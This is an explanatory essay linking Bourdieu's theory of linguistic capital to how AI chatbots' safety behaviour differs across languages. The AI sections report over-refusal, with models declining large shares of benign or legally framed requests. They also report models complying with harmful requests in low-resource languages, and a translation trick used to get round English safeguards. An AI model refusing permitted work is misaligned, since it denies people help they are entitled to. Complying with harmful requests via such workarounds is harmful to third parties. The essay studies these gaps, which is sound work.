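# Bourdieu's linguistic capital and the uneven safety of AI systems across languages

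## Safety behaviour, language and the people affected

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can converse in dozens of languages, but they do not behave equally well in all of them. Some models refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in another language. Some refuse harmless requests more often in one language than in another. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that command of the socially approved language is a kind of capital that people can turn into qualifications, contacts and money. Do the safety gaps in AI systems further disadvantage people who already have little of that capital, and does the effect last? Or can users work around the gaps, and developers close them, before they change anyone's prospects?

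OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of all people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year. The figure for the second quarter was 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the next edition of Microsoft's report. That is only about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI's reported weekly users, although Microsoft's measure covers any generative AI product. Microsoft's figure may well be low, because it is extrapolated from anonymised data from the company's own software, with corrections for device market share, internet access and population.

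AI use is more common in richer countries. IT之家 reports that the rate in the second quarter was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, a slightly wider gap than three months earlier. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to better performance in Asian languages. If that is right, language already affects who uses these systems.

English had 1.49 billion speakers in 2026, roughly 18% of the world's population, according to the language catalogue Ethnologue. Of these, 372 million are native speakers and 1.12 billion learned it as a second language. There is no agreed test of how much English makes someone a speaker, and looser criteria push the total towards two billion. Even on that count, about three people in four do not speak it.

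### How a model learns to refuse

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, developers start building a model with pre-training, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through it. When a prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text and will continue dangerous text as readily as harmless text.

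How well it does so in a given language depends heavily on how much of that language the training text contained. Researchers call languages such as English, Chinese and Spanish high-resource because developers have plenty of digital text and annotated data in them. In *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes low-resource languages as those with limited computer-readable data. A language can be low-resource because few people speak it, because its speakers have put little of it into digital form, or because nobody has the means to do computational work on it. The number of speakers is a poor guide. Swahili has about 95 million speakers and still lacks enough digitised text, while Welsh, with far fewer, benefits from long efforts to document it. Models generally perform worse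 in low-resource languages, including on safety, because a model must reliably interpret a request in Lao before it can reliably classify it as dangerous.

A base model is not fit for public use, so developers put it through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones with care. The model learns to refuse from examples, most of which are in English.

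Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) give several reasons for this in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Native speakers who will write and check dangerous requests are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation translates the words but adds no local context. Developers can ask another language model to translate harmful requests, but it will often refuse because of its own safety training.

Developers are left hoping that refusals learned in English will carry over to other languages. They do to a fair extent, especially in more capable models. But Neuwinger and colleagues argue that the effect weakens in languages with very little data, and weakens further where recognising the danger requires local knowledge, such as the name of an extremist movement or a slur against a particular community. A model may parse a sentence correctly without having the local information that would show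 it is dangerous. The resulting gaps can be wide. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English and 5% to 60% in Somali. But Neuwinger and colleagues found that one large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was easiest to lead into unsafe responses in English.

Companies rarely rely on the model's own training alone. Many add a guard model, a separate model that labels the user's request, the draft answer or both as safe or harmful, so that the system can block what the main model lets through. This second check could in principle make up for uneven safety training, but it has tended to share the same weakness because its developers drew on the same kind of data. *SEALGuard* (2025), a project on Southeast Asian languages, describes the leading guard models of the time as mainly trained and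 tested on English.

Coverage has widened since. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives the reported coverage of two guard models, 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. However, much of the multilingual data behind such tools is machine-translated from English safety data. Koyejo told Stanford HAI about automatic translations into Vietnamese that made sense word by word but were still highly unnatural. A guard model trained on such text has had little exposure to the way people actually write.

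Outside English, guard models typically fail by missing harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports figures for Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, on two multilingual collections of requests. When the model flagged a request as harmful, it was right about 95% of the time, but it caught only 58% of the harmful requests in one collection and 29% in the other. These figures pool all the languages in each collection, so they don't show how much better the model does in English alone.

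These gaps are not inherent to the languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on English and ten Indic languages. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well it catches harm while avoiding false alarms. The score was very slightly lower for the Indic languages than for English, by about 0.012 on users' requests and 0.010 on models' answers. Training the guard required building a dataset first, and most of the world's languages don't have one.

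### Harmful answers and over-refusal

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a feverish three-year-old can have. A good answer explains that the dose depends on the child's weight and age, gives the minimum time between doses, and tells the parent to check the packet or ask a pharmacist. If the chatbot gives the adult dose, the answer is harmful. If it replies that it cannot discuss medicines, it is over-refusing, which means treating a legitimate request as dangerous. Either mistake may leave the child without proper treatment, though only the first looks like a safety failure from outside.

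Researchers usually measure harmful answers by sending a model risky requests and calculating the harmful-response rate, the share of answers that a human or automated judge marks as harmful. To measure over-refusal, they send safe requests that resemble dangerous ones and count how many the model declines. XSTest and OR-Bench are two well-known collections of these safe requests. According to *PowerBench* (2026), both found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones.

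A model that rarely gives harmful answers can still refuse many harmless requests. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to no more than about 0.5% of requests on average, whether the requests were in English, translated or adapted to local circumstances. It also refused 31.8% of the supposedly harmless requests in one test set and 45.1% in the other. These refusal rates probably overstate how often it refused legitimate requests. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample of the prompts and agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels. When they disagreed, it was often because a softened request still read as harmful to them. Deciding what counts as a legitimate request is hard in any language, and harder when the people labelling the requests do not speak it.

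Over-refusal can also hinder serious work. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, using French and German prompts from OR-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of the French prompts on sexual topics when they had no introduction. It refused 56% when an opening line placed the request in the setting of a supreme court, although that context would be expected to make the request look more legitimate. The model's German results were similar, but the opening line had a far weaker effect on another model, Apertus, in German than in French. Both are high-resource languages, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain that difference.

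Some replies are neither harmful nor refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined how models responded to harmful requests when they did not call an external tool. For the small model Qwen-2.5-3B, only 22% of such replies in Lao and 20% in Haitian Creole were refusals. Most of the rest were misunderstandings or deflections because of the language. These percentages are based on few replies, because the model nearly always called the tool. A parent who asks such a model about paracetamol in Lao may get no useful answer, and a harmful-response rate would not count that failure.

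The tests also leave unclear who is harmed when a model gives a harmful answer. Many of the risky requests are very different from the parent's question. The templates that Neuwinger and colleagues used have blanks for such things as an illicit substance or a software vulnerability, and a helpful reply to these requests mainly endangers people other than the user. The user may not even speak the language, since an English speaker can use a translation program to put a forbidden request into a language with weaker safeguards. A test that mimics this can show that the safeguard is weak in Zulu, for example, without showing that Zulu speakers are harmed. Ordinary users of low-resource languages do seem to face some added risk, however. Deng and colleagues, in a 2024 study summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that these languages drew more harmful content even when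 nobody was trying to get round the safeguards.

### Three groups of users

At least three groups of speakers need to be distinguished, because the likely causes of bad treatment and the evidence differ between them. Writers on AI and language often treat these groups as one population, which they call "non-English speakers" or "non-native speakers".

People who write in their own language, whether Swahili, Vietnamese or Lao, bear the full effect of uneven training data. Researchers know most about this group because the basic experiment is simple. They put the same request to a model in several languages and compare the answers, as in *SomaliBench Eval* and the work of Neuwinger and colleagues. The main weakness of this method is the translation. If the Somali version of a request is clumsy, a strange answer may result from the wording and be poor evidence of how the model treats Somali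 as people write it. The group is also very mixed. French has abundant training data and Somali does not, so an average over "languages other than English" hides the difference between their speakers.

More than a billion people could write to an AI system in English as a second language. Any worse treatment they receive would have to come from how the model responds to unusual grammar and word choice, or to something they mention about themselves, such as the country they come from. A shortage of text or safety training cannot explain it, since English has more of both than any other language. To find the cause, researchers have to keep the request in English and vary only the phrasing or the personal details. Translated tests do not do this, and there is much less evidence about this group than about people who write in other languages.

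Speakers of non-standard varieties of English are a separate case. Many speakers of African American English, for example, have spoken English all their lives, but schools and employers commonly treat their variety as incorrect, even though it has its own consistent grammar. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Koyejo points to work by Diyi Yang showing that language models can be systematically wrong on African American varieties. This evidence about accuracy gives some reason to suspect problems with harmful answers and refusals too, but that needs separate testing because a model could misread a dialect and still refuse the right requests.

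The boundaries between languages are not sharp. Ethnologue lists Nigerian Pidgin, with about 121 million speakers, as a language separate from English, though English speakers would recognise much of its vocabulary. In one day, someone in Lagos might write to a chatbot in Yoruba, in Pidgin, and in formal English for a job application, and could meet a different standard of safety each time.

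## Bourdieu's account of language as capital

An employer in Lagos will probably expect a job application in formal English. The same application in Pidgin might be just as clear, but it would help the applicant much less. Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) built a theory to explain why some ways of speaking bring rewards that others don't, who gets to learn them, and how families pass the advantage down.

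His best-known book on the subject is *Reproduction in Education, Society and Culture*, which he wrote with the sociologist Jean-Claude Passeron and published in French in 1970. It argues that schools help preserve class differences while appearing to judge pupils on merit. Bourdieu applied the approach to language in a 1977 article, *L'économie des échanges linguistiques* ("The economics of linguistic exchanges"), and at greater length in the essays in *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991).

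Bourdieu argued against linguists who treated a language as a store that belongs equally to all its speakers. The nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte had described language as a kind of wealth that everyone can use at once without reducing the supply. Bourdieu replied that almost everyone can speak, but the ability to speak in a way that gets a hearing on formal occasions is scarce, and people's chances of acquiring it depend on where they start in society.

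### The forms of capital

In *The Forms of Capital* (1986), Bourdieu defines capital as accumulated labour. It takes time to build up, and its owner can use it to gain more. He contrasts real societies with roulette, where every spin is independent of the last and anyone can become rich in a moment. In real societies, what people and their families have already accumulated affects what they can gain next.

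Economic capital is money and whatever converts directly into it, such as property. Social capital is what people can obtain through lasting relationships. It depends on how many contacts they can call on and how much capital those contacts have. Cultural capital covers knowledge, skills, tastes and manners, along with the objects and certificates that go with them. Bourdieu introduced the idea of cultural capital to explain class differences in children's school performance without attributing them to natural ability.

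Cultural capital can exist in three states. Embodied cultural capital is part of a person, such as a trained ear or an educated accent. Bourdieu compares it to a muscular physique or a suntan, because nobody can buy it ready-made or have someone else acquire it for them. Objectified cultural capital consists of objects such as books, dictionaries, paintings and machines. A person can inherit a library, but needs embodied capital to make use of it. Institutionalised cultural capital consists mainly of educational qualifications. Self-taught people may have to prove what they know at any time, but a degree keeps its official value even if the graduate has forgotten most of the course.

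Linguistic capital is mainly embodied. A command of formal French or English takes years to acquire and usually keeps some trace of where the speaker learned it. Grammars, dictionaries and literary classics are its objectified forms, and a language certificate can institutionalise it. In *Language and Symbolic Power*, Bourdieu also distinguishes the command needed for acceptable everyday speech from the greater resources needed to write something others consider worth publishing, which many competent speakers lack.

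For Bourdieu, command of a language counts as capital only where other people reward it. He calls a setting a linguistic market when people there value some ways of speaking more than others. Classrooms, courts and job interviews are all linguistic markets. Whether a conversation with a chatbot is one depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. A person's linguistic capital can vary from one market to another. Fluent Béarnais, the regional language of Béarn in south-west France, was an asset among villagers and a handicap in a French examination.

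### What it costs to convert capital

People can turn one form of capital into another, but conversion takes work. Bourdieu measures this work in labour-time, meaning the time spent building up the original capital plus the time needed to change its form. Parents with money can buy themselves free time, spend it teaching a young child, and later support that child through a long education, though the return may take decades or never come. To turn money into social capital, people have to make visits, choose presents and give others their attention for years before asking for anything, and the others may still be ungrateful.

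Cultural capital turns into money mostly in the job market, and increasingly only when a qualification backs it up. This route benefits well-off families because it hides the inheritance. Everyone can see a bequest, and the law can limit it, but hardly anyone notices a parent correcting a child's grammar at dinner. However, the better people disguise a transfer, the more they risk losing. A child may fail the examination, and parents can't bequeath or sell a degree as they could a share.

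Some children need more time and effort than others to learn the same formal French. A child whose home speech is close to the French taught at school has a head start. For a child whose home speech is far from it, Bourdieu counts the early years as time lost twice over, because the child must then spend more time correcting what those years taught.

### From a common language to unequal careers

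Bourdieu's account of how language controls access to other capital begins with a market in which people judge every way of speaking by one standard. France did not always have such a market. Until the eighteenth century, speech in the north varied from parish to parish. Villagers might look down on the speech of the next village, but nobody needed to treat one variety as the norm for the rest.

According to Bourdieu, the language of cultivated circles in Paris began to displace the written dialects of the central provinces in the fourteenth century. In the south, it began to replace the dialects in legal documents only in the sixteenth century, and most people there kept speaking their dialects. The northern dialects lost standing once people stopped writing in them. The word *patois* had meant speech that was hard to understand, but a 1690 dictionary used it for the corrupt, coarse speech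 of common people.

The French Revolution made French the national language. Priests, doctors and teachers in the provinces often knew French and the local dialect, so they gained a near-monopoly on dealings with the central government. Bourdieu doubts, however, that laws alone could have spread French much further. A state can force people to learn a language but can't easily make them use it at home. He thinks the decisive change came in the nineteenth century, when France developed national qualifications and a national job market. In regions with little industry, a post in the administration was especially attractive, and school seemed to be the only way to get one. Parents began speaking French to their children to improve their chances, which helped destroy their own dialect. French had become the legitimate language, the variety that people treat as correct even if they don't speak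 it well themselves.

Schools then reward command of that language without fully teaching it. In a 1973 essay excerpted in New Learning Online's *Pierre Bourdieu on Cultural Capital*, Bourdieu argues that teaching presupposes a familiarity with the dominant culture that only some families provide. For example, a teacher might mark an essay down as clumsy without having explained what would make it elegant, an explanation that pupils who grew up with that kind of prose don't need.

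In *Language and Symbolic Power*, Bourdieu points out that children who struggle most to adopt the language of school tend to do badly and leave early, so those who most need the teaching get the least of it. But they stay long enough to learn which way of speaking is supposed to be correct. Schooling therefore spreads respect for the legitimate language much more evenly than the ability to use it.

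*Linguistic capital and bodily hexis in Pierre Bourdieu* provides some direct evidence of how teachers respond to speech. In this Brazilian study of school projects and oral presentations, teachers gave better marks to pupils whose speech and bearing were closer to those of classes rich in legitimate cultural capital. This fits the theory, but we would expect the same result if those pupils tended to give better presentations, so a convincing test would have to hold the content constant.

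Qualifications make these differences official. Bourdieu's example is the *concours*, the competitive examination for many elite schools and public posts in France. The last candidate to pass and the first to fail may have nearly the same marks, but they leave with very different prospects. Qualifications also let employers compare applicants and estimate their monetary value, which sets a rough exchange rate between cultural capital and money.

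Employers also respond to speech itself. *Bourdieu and the economics of language in Catalonia* (Woolard, 2023) quotes Bourdieu's claim in the 1977 article that linguistic characteristics "very strongly influence employment chances and occupational success". He thought much of the reward came from scarcity. Being able to read is worth more where few people can, and a polished command of the legitimate language would likewise bring less advantage if everyone had the same opportunity to acquire it.

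### Staying silent

Much of the sorting happens before anyone judges the speaker, because people learn from experience how others are likely to receive what they say and adjust in advance. Bourdieu calls this self-censorship. It affects which language people choose, how carefully they speak and what they are willing to say. He thinks people usually do it without calculation, as part of what he calls the habitus, the lasting habits and expectations that they acquire from their circumstances, mostly without noticing.

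Bourdieu describes an elderly village woman in a small Béarnais town in 1963. She spoke a mixture of French and dialect to a young shopkeeper from a larger town, Béarnais to a woman of about her own age who came from the villages, strongly corrected French to a minor official, and Béarnais again to a roadworker from the villages. He adds that an educated interviewer from the city would have heard only her careful French, or silence. An interview is also a formal market, so a researcher who measures people's language there may be measuring how they respond to being tested.

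Self-censorship can keep people out of positions that are open to them. Bourdieu tells of a peasant who won the most votes in his village but never considered becoming mayor, although no rule kept him out of office. He explained, in French, that he did not know how to speak, meaning that he did not have the French he thought a mayor needed.

According to Bourdieu, people in the middle of the social scale know the linguistic norm well enough to worry about it but not well enough to relax, so they over-correct themselves and make new mistakes. People born into the dominant class can speak casually because their ordinary speech largely defines the norm.

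Bourdieu accepts that people can depart from the legitimate language among friends and family without being disadvantaged, and that some spend nearly their whole lives in such company. But people lose this freedom when they have to deal with a court, a school or an employer.

These steps form a loop. Parents who speak the legitimate language pass it on at home. Their children do better at school, gain better qualifications and jobs, and raise children with the same advantage. Bourdieu calls this reproduction, meaning that an unequal distribution of capital brings about a similar distribution later. No one has to intend it. A teacher who conscientiously corrects pupils' French and an employer who hires the most articulate candidate can both contribute while trying to be fair.

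### Misrecognition and the mayor of Pau

Bourdieu thinks people generally don't see this loop as inheritance, which makes it easier to maintain. They hear an educated way of speaking as a sign of intelligence or good character and overlook how the speaker acquired it. He calls this misrecognition, by which he means accepting an arbitrary hierarchy as natural or deserved. Capital that people misrecognize as authority or merit becomes what he calls symbolic capital.

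His main linguistic example comes from Pau, a large town in Béarn. At a ceremony in honour of a Béarnais poet, the mayor addressed the audience in Béarnais. A French-language newspaper in the province reported that the audience "was greatly moved by this thoughtful gesture". Bourdieu finds this odd because Béarnais was the mother tongue of both the mayor and his audience. Speaking it to them is hardly a favour unless everyone assumes that a formal speech ought to be in French.

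The mayor could therefore profit from the higher status of French while speaking Béarnais. He was a qualified professor and the mayor of a large town, so people took his command of French for granted, and no journalist would have thought of praising it. By choosing Béarnais he kept the standing of an educated French speaker and gained credit for his warmth. Bourdieu calls this a strategy of condescension. It works only because French still ranks above Béarnais, even though speaking Béarnais looks like a rejection of that ranking.

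A peasant who gave the same speech in equally good Béarnais would not have been praised for it, because listeners would have assumed he could not manage French. Bourdieu concludes that the value of an utterance depends on who says it and what else that person could have said. He also predicts that if Béarnais ever becomes normal on formal occasions, French speakers of secure standing will be the ones to introduce it.

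A single newspaper sentence is weak evidence of what the audience thought. They may simply have been glad to hear their language at a public event, where it was seldom used. Bourdieu himself had mixed feelings about Béarnais. According to *Les étranges relations au béarnais de Bourdieu* (Milhé, 2020), he spoke in a documentary of his "hatred of accent", yet he sponsored bilingual schools in Pau.

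People can be subject to misrecognition and still understand the consequences of how they speak. Bourdieu criticises two scholars for missing this in opposite ways. He says the British sociologist Basil Bernstein treated the elaborate speech of the educated as a standard that other speakers fell short of, and ignored the social conditions that gave it its prestige. The American linguist William Labov defended the speech of Black teenagers in poor neighbourhoods as more precise than middle-class verbiage. Bourdieu thought Labov forgot how widely people share the dominant standard. Labov himself had found that recent immigrants judged non-standard accents severely, including their own. Telling people that their dialect is as good as any other may be linguistically correct, but interviewers will still judge them by the dominant standard.

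### Prestige without the state

The French case doesn't show whether a language gets its value from the state, the schools or the wealthy, because all three favoured the same one. In Catalonia, the three were split between two languages. Catalonia was one of the richest parts of Spain for much of the twentieth century, and many of its middle-class families spoke Catalan. The Spanish state and its schools used Castilian, the language usually called Spanish outside Spain, and Catalan had little place in public life, particularly under Franco's dictatorship. Castilian was also the language of many industrial workers, who had migrated from poorer regions.

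The anthropologist Kathryn Woolard used this case against Bourdieu in *Language variation and cultural hegemony* (1985). She argued that theorists of reproduction put too much weight on formal institutions such as schools. She also argued that they portrayed the dominant ideology as impossible to see through, which did not match how working-class and minority communities behaved.

Woolard's evidence came partly from an experiment she began in 1980, soon after Spain's return to democracy. Secondary school students in Barcelona listened to recordings of the same people speaking Catalan and Castilian and rated each voice without knowing that they were hearing anyone twice. This design, which linguists call a matched-guise test, keeps the speaker constant so that only the language varies. Woolard reports that native speakers of both languages rated the same person higher on traits such as intelligence,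 leadership and cultivation in the Catalan recording. Catalan had not yet become a language of instruction in schools, so its prestige could not have come from schooling.

This result contradicts part of the theory and supports another part. Bourdieu wrote in 1977 that "a language is worth what those who speak it are worth", and in Catalonia, Catalan speakers tended to be better off. *Catalan and Castilian as Prestige Languages* similarly reports that the upper classes and many immigrants' children in wealthy Catalonia preferred Catalan, but that the language did not have the same prestige in every region where people spoke it. Prestige seems to follow the standing of the speakers. A state and its schools can reinforce it but are not necessary for it.

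Catalonia after it regained its autonomy in 1979 is an even better test, because the government deliberately spread the prestigious language. A 1983 law brought Catalan into compulsory schooling alongside Castilian, and by 1993 most schools taught mainly in Catalan. If the schools had spread only respect for Catalan, working-class Castilian speakers would have gained little. In a 1980 experiment, speaking Catalan raised the status of students who were not native speakers but reduced their solidarity, the sense of belonging with others. When Woolard and Gahng repeated the experiment in 1987, this barrier had weakened, and the conflict between status and solidarity appeared to have gone.

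Woolard also studied one secondary school in 1987 and again in 2007. In 1987, the only native Castilian speakers who could get by in spoken Catalan were middle-class, and students told her privately that they were ashamed of speaking it badly. By 2007, some students from poor neighbourhoods spoke it fluently, and nobody mentioned shame. Many could no longer tell native speakers from people who had learned Catalan at school. Self-censorship had faded as second-language speech became ordinary, which Bourdieu's account gives little reason to expect.

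Misrecognition may have grown. In 1987 students said that Catalans were refined and Castilians less cultured. By 2007 more of them said that the Catalan language itself sounded refined. Woolard takes this as a possible early sign of the process Bourdieu described, in which schooling hides the social origins of a language's prestige. She also found that people who hardly used Catalan were more likely than before to be working-class or migrants from abroad. Catalan had become easier to acquire, and not having it may have become a clearer mark of low status.

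Woolard also objects that Bourdieu ties the profit from culture to scarcity, whereas a language becomes more useful as more people speak it. An accent may impress because it is rare, but English is valuable largely because so many people can use it with one another. The two effects can coexist, since basic English can be common and useful while the polished English of a good cover letter remains scarce.

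### Language proficiency and earnings

Economists have their own explanation for why language skills raise wages. Gary Becker, who did much to develop the theory of human capital, treated education and skills as investments that make workers more productive. On this view, a waiter who learns a second language can serve more customers, so the restaurant can afford to pay more. Bourdieu objected that Becker counted school fees and lost wages but missed the most important investment, the culture that children absorb at home. He argued that ability is partly a product of that investment, so two people can spend the same amount on schooling and get different returns.

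Not all economists accepted Becker's explanation either. As Woolard notes, Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that a university could work as a filter, sorting people and signalling their qualities to employers without making them more productive. Arrow's view is closer to Bourdieu's than Becker's is. A student in Barcelona told Woolard much the same thing in the 1980s, saying that someone who knows Catalan might know other things too.

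All of these theories are consistent with higher wages for people who speak the right language, so the size of the premium can't show which is correct. Who receives it is more informative. If language skills pay because they are useful, people who learn the language later should benefit, mainly in jobs that use it. If employers treat the language as a marker of class, it should also pay in jobs that hardly need it. If class reproduction is as rigid as Bourdieu sometimes suggests, people from poor families should gain little from learning the language at school.

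In one of several studies of Catalonia that Woolard reviews, Sílvio Rendon used census data from 1991 and 1996 and found that people who could read and speak Catalan were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to have a job, after adjusting for schooling and place of residence. People born elsewhere in Spain benefited at least as much as those born in Catalonia. But respondents rated their own Catalan, and people in good jobs may be more willing to say they know it. Some of the effect may also arise because having a job leads people to use Catalan, since many Castilian speakers told interviewers that they had started using it only after getting a job.

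Antonio Di Paolo and Josep Lluís Raymond used a 2006 survey of first- and second-generation immigrants, with roots elsewhere in Spain or abroad, to estimate that proficiency in Catalan raised monthly earnings by 18%. Only the more educated benefited. This does not necessarily show that people need other capital before language skills raise their earnings, because the study counted only people who could write Catalan as proficient, and jobs that require little education seldom involve much writing. A premium for writing in those jobs would have been better evidence of class signalling, but the researchers did not find one.

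The most direct test uses the 1983 school reform. Lorenzo Cappellari and Di Paolo compared people born between 1961 and 1982 who had gone to school in Catalonia. The oldest had no bilingual schooling, and those born from 1977 onwards had it throughout. An ordinary year of schooling raised earnings by about 6.5%, and each year of bilingual schooling added another 1.4%. To check whether some wider change explained the result, they ran the same analysis on people of the same ages in monolingual parts of Spain and on older Catalans to whom they assigned an imaginary reform. Neither group showed a similar effect.

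People from low-status families without a Catalan background were among those who gained most, while people from higher-status Catalan families gained nothing. Bourdieu thought that families who could not pass on the right language at home would never get enough of it from school to profit. Here the school apparently did provide enough, and this narrowed an existing pay gap. The study can't show whether Catalan made people more productive or made them look more acceptable to employers, but both groups of theorists would have to accept that the state had changed who benefited.

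Teaching in a second language can also hurt the pupils with the least support at home. Woolard cites research on Madrid primary schools that introduced Spanish-English bilingual programmes, where children of less educated parents did worse in the subjects taught in English. In an evening course in Catalan for adults, the anthropologist Susan Frekko found that middle-class Castilian speakers, some of whom spoke little Catalan, got the best final grades. The native Catalan speakers in the class had working-class jobs and did less well. The course rewarded skills with written, school-like language, which the middle-class students had acquired in Castilian. Knowing how institutions want people to use language is a different kind of capital from knowing the language itself, and it can carry over from one language to another.

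This evidence all comes from one rich region where the local government strongly supported the language. Woolard calls the number of studies strikingly small, and none of them follows families across generations, which would be the real test of reproduction. The studies support Bourdieu's claim that people can convert language into jobs and pay, but they fit less well with the idea that schools cannot change who can do so.

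### Social mobility and the charge of determinism

The British sociologist John Goldthorpe raised a broader objection in a 2007 article on cultural capital. If schools mostly confirm what families have passed on, the expansion of education in the twentieth century should have done little for children whose parents had barely been to school. But many of them gained qualifications that their parents lacked and moved into better jobs. Goldthorpe concluded that schools can give children a good deal that their families could not, and that Bourdieu's theory of reproduction was therefore wrong. He did not deny that educational inequality persists, but he argued that the theory predicts too little social mobility.

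Goldthorpe's evidence is about how many people rise, whereas Bourdieu's claim is largely about how their chances compare with other people's. The number who rise can grow even if relative chances stay the same. Suppose that 10% of working-class children and 40% of middle-class children go to university, and that a generation later the figures are 30% and 72%. The working-class share has tripled, which is an enormous change for the people concerned, but in both generations the odds of going to university are six times as high for a middle-class child.

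A related reply comes from Bourdieu's view that a qualification's value depends partly on its scarcity. When more people get degrees, each degree may be worth less, and families with money or contacts can look for a rarer one. The average level of education can then rise a long way without changing who gets the best jobs. But showing that this has happened takes evidence from the job market in each case. The Catalan reform spread a valuable skill, and the newcomers did earn more.

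Reay (2022), in *The more things change the more they stay the same*, reports a related complaint that *Reproduction* is deterministic and too pessimistic about educational change. Reay also notes that admirers praised its analysis of how schooling and class inequality are connected, and defends its continuing relevance. Bourdieu himself blamed the title for some of the criticism. According to Broady (2008), in *Förord till den svenska översättningen*, the preface to the Swedish translation, he said that calling the book *La reproduction* was among the things he regretted most, because people read only titles.

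Bourdieu does allow for exceptions. The conversion of capital can fail, unregulated markets survive among friends, and a form of speech keeps its value only while the institutions behind it last. He observed that people who defended Latin in French schools were in effect defending the market for it, since knowing Latin would bring little reward without schools to produce people who valued it. On this account, altering what schools and employers reward is a more powerful way to bring about change than learning the prestigious language.

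Bourdieu's treatment of people who succeed against the odds is harder to defend. In the 1973 essay excerpted by New Learning Online, he says that the few people schools promote from the dominated classes help make the system look fair. He may be right, but if failures are evidence of reproduction and successes help conceal it, no pattern of results could count against the theory. To make it testable, its defenders need to specify in advance how much mobility would contradict it.

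Lareau and Weininger (2003), in *Cultural capital in educational research*, offer one way to make the idea more precise, which is to tie cultural capital to the standards by which institutions evaluate people. A researcher then has to identify a particular standard, find out which families can meet it, and see what they gain by doing so. Lareau and Weininger illustrate this with two African-American families, one middle-class and one below the poverty line. The middle-class family showed cultural capital in its dealings with the school in a way that the poorer family did not. Such a comparison can reveal an advantage as someone uses it, but showing that the advantage adds up to lasting inequality is much harder. Collins (2009) reviewed decades of research on reproduction in schools and found mixed results and no settled explanation of how events in classrooms combine with the wider society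 to produce such inequality.

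## What the theory must show about AI systems

One bad answer from a chatbot, like one correction from a teacher, is a small event, and many must add up before anyone's position in society changes. Several scholars have applied Bourdieu's ideas to language technology, but most write about how well it works in different languages or whose way of writing it favours, and say little about safety.

### Bourdieu in research on language technology

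The fullest application of the theory is to speech recognition. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) describes speech recognition as a linguistic market in which some voices get a useful response and others don't. Developers set the terms of this market when they choose training recordings, decide what counts as a correct transcript, or send speakers of unsupported languages to an English-only service. Word error rate, the standard measure of quality, counts every wrong word equally, even one that changes the meaning of what a patient told a clinic.

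Cunningham and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. People for whom the software works badly stop using it, so developers receive fewer corrections and less speech from them, and the software's performance for them falls further behind. This comes close to reproduction, but the loop concerns the software's persistently poor performance, and any effect on the speakers' lives would need separate evidence. The paper cites earlier measurements of error rates and reports no experiment of its own. It also uses "misrecognition" for failures such as wrong transcripts, which is not Bourdieu's sense of the word.

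*Linguistic Capital and Cultural Boundaries in Artificial Intelligence* (Ai, 2025) compares multilingual answers from ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Ai argues that Chinese works as a default framework in DeepSeek, shaping style and meaning even when the answer is in another language, and calls this power "symbolic sovereignty". If that is right, the legitimate language of a chatbot depends partly on who built it and need not be English. Comparing texts can reveal one language's influence on another but not whether it leaves any user worse off.

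Other researchers start from standard language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is better or more correct than the rest. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that chatbots reinforce this belief. In one study it cites, native speakers of several varieties of English rated a chatbot's replies to non-standard varieties 10% worse for lack of comprehension and 22% worse for demeaning content than its replies to standard ones. The review touches on safety when it discusses systems that mistake a non-standard variety for hateful speech and refuse to respond. It also lists wider consequences, such as users coming to think less of their own speech, but presents these as plausible extensions of older research on people.

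Two shorter treatments are purely theoretical. *The Role of Ai's Linguistic Habitus in Reproducing and Combating Social Inequalities* (Echániz Jiménez, 2025) argues that language models acquire a habitus from the "legitimate" texts in their training data, and that with better training they could promote equality. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) draws on Bourdieu to argue that the legitimacy of a language serves the material interests of dominant groups.

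There is also evidence that AI can supply linguistic capital to people who lack it. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) analysed over a million research abstracts and found that native and non-native English speakers became more alike in the variety of their vocabulary after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers inferred who was a native speaker from the origins of names, which must misclassify many people, and a richer vocabulary doesn't guarantee a publication or a job. Still, the non-native speakers seem to have borrowed some linguistic capital from AI, although Bourdieu thought nobody could have embodied capital acquired on their behalf.

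### The five claims

Bourdieu's loop runs from unequal command of a language, through unequal rewards, to unequal lives. Gaps in AI safety can form part of such a loop only if five claims are true:

1. Safety behaviour is worse in some languages, or for some speakers, than for others.
2. The shortfall falls on people who already have less linguistic capital.
3. It harms the users themselves.
4. They cannot cheaply avoid it.
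5. The losses turn into lasting losses of health, money, qualifications or standing.

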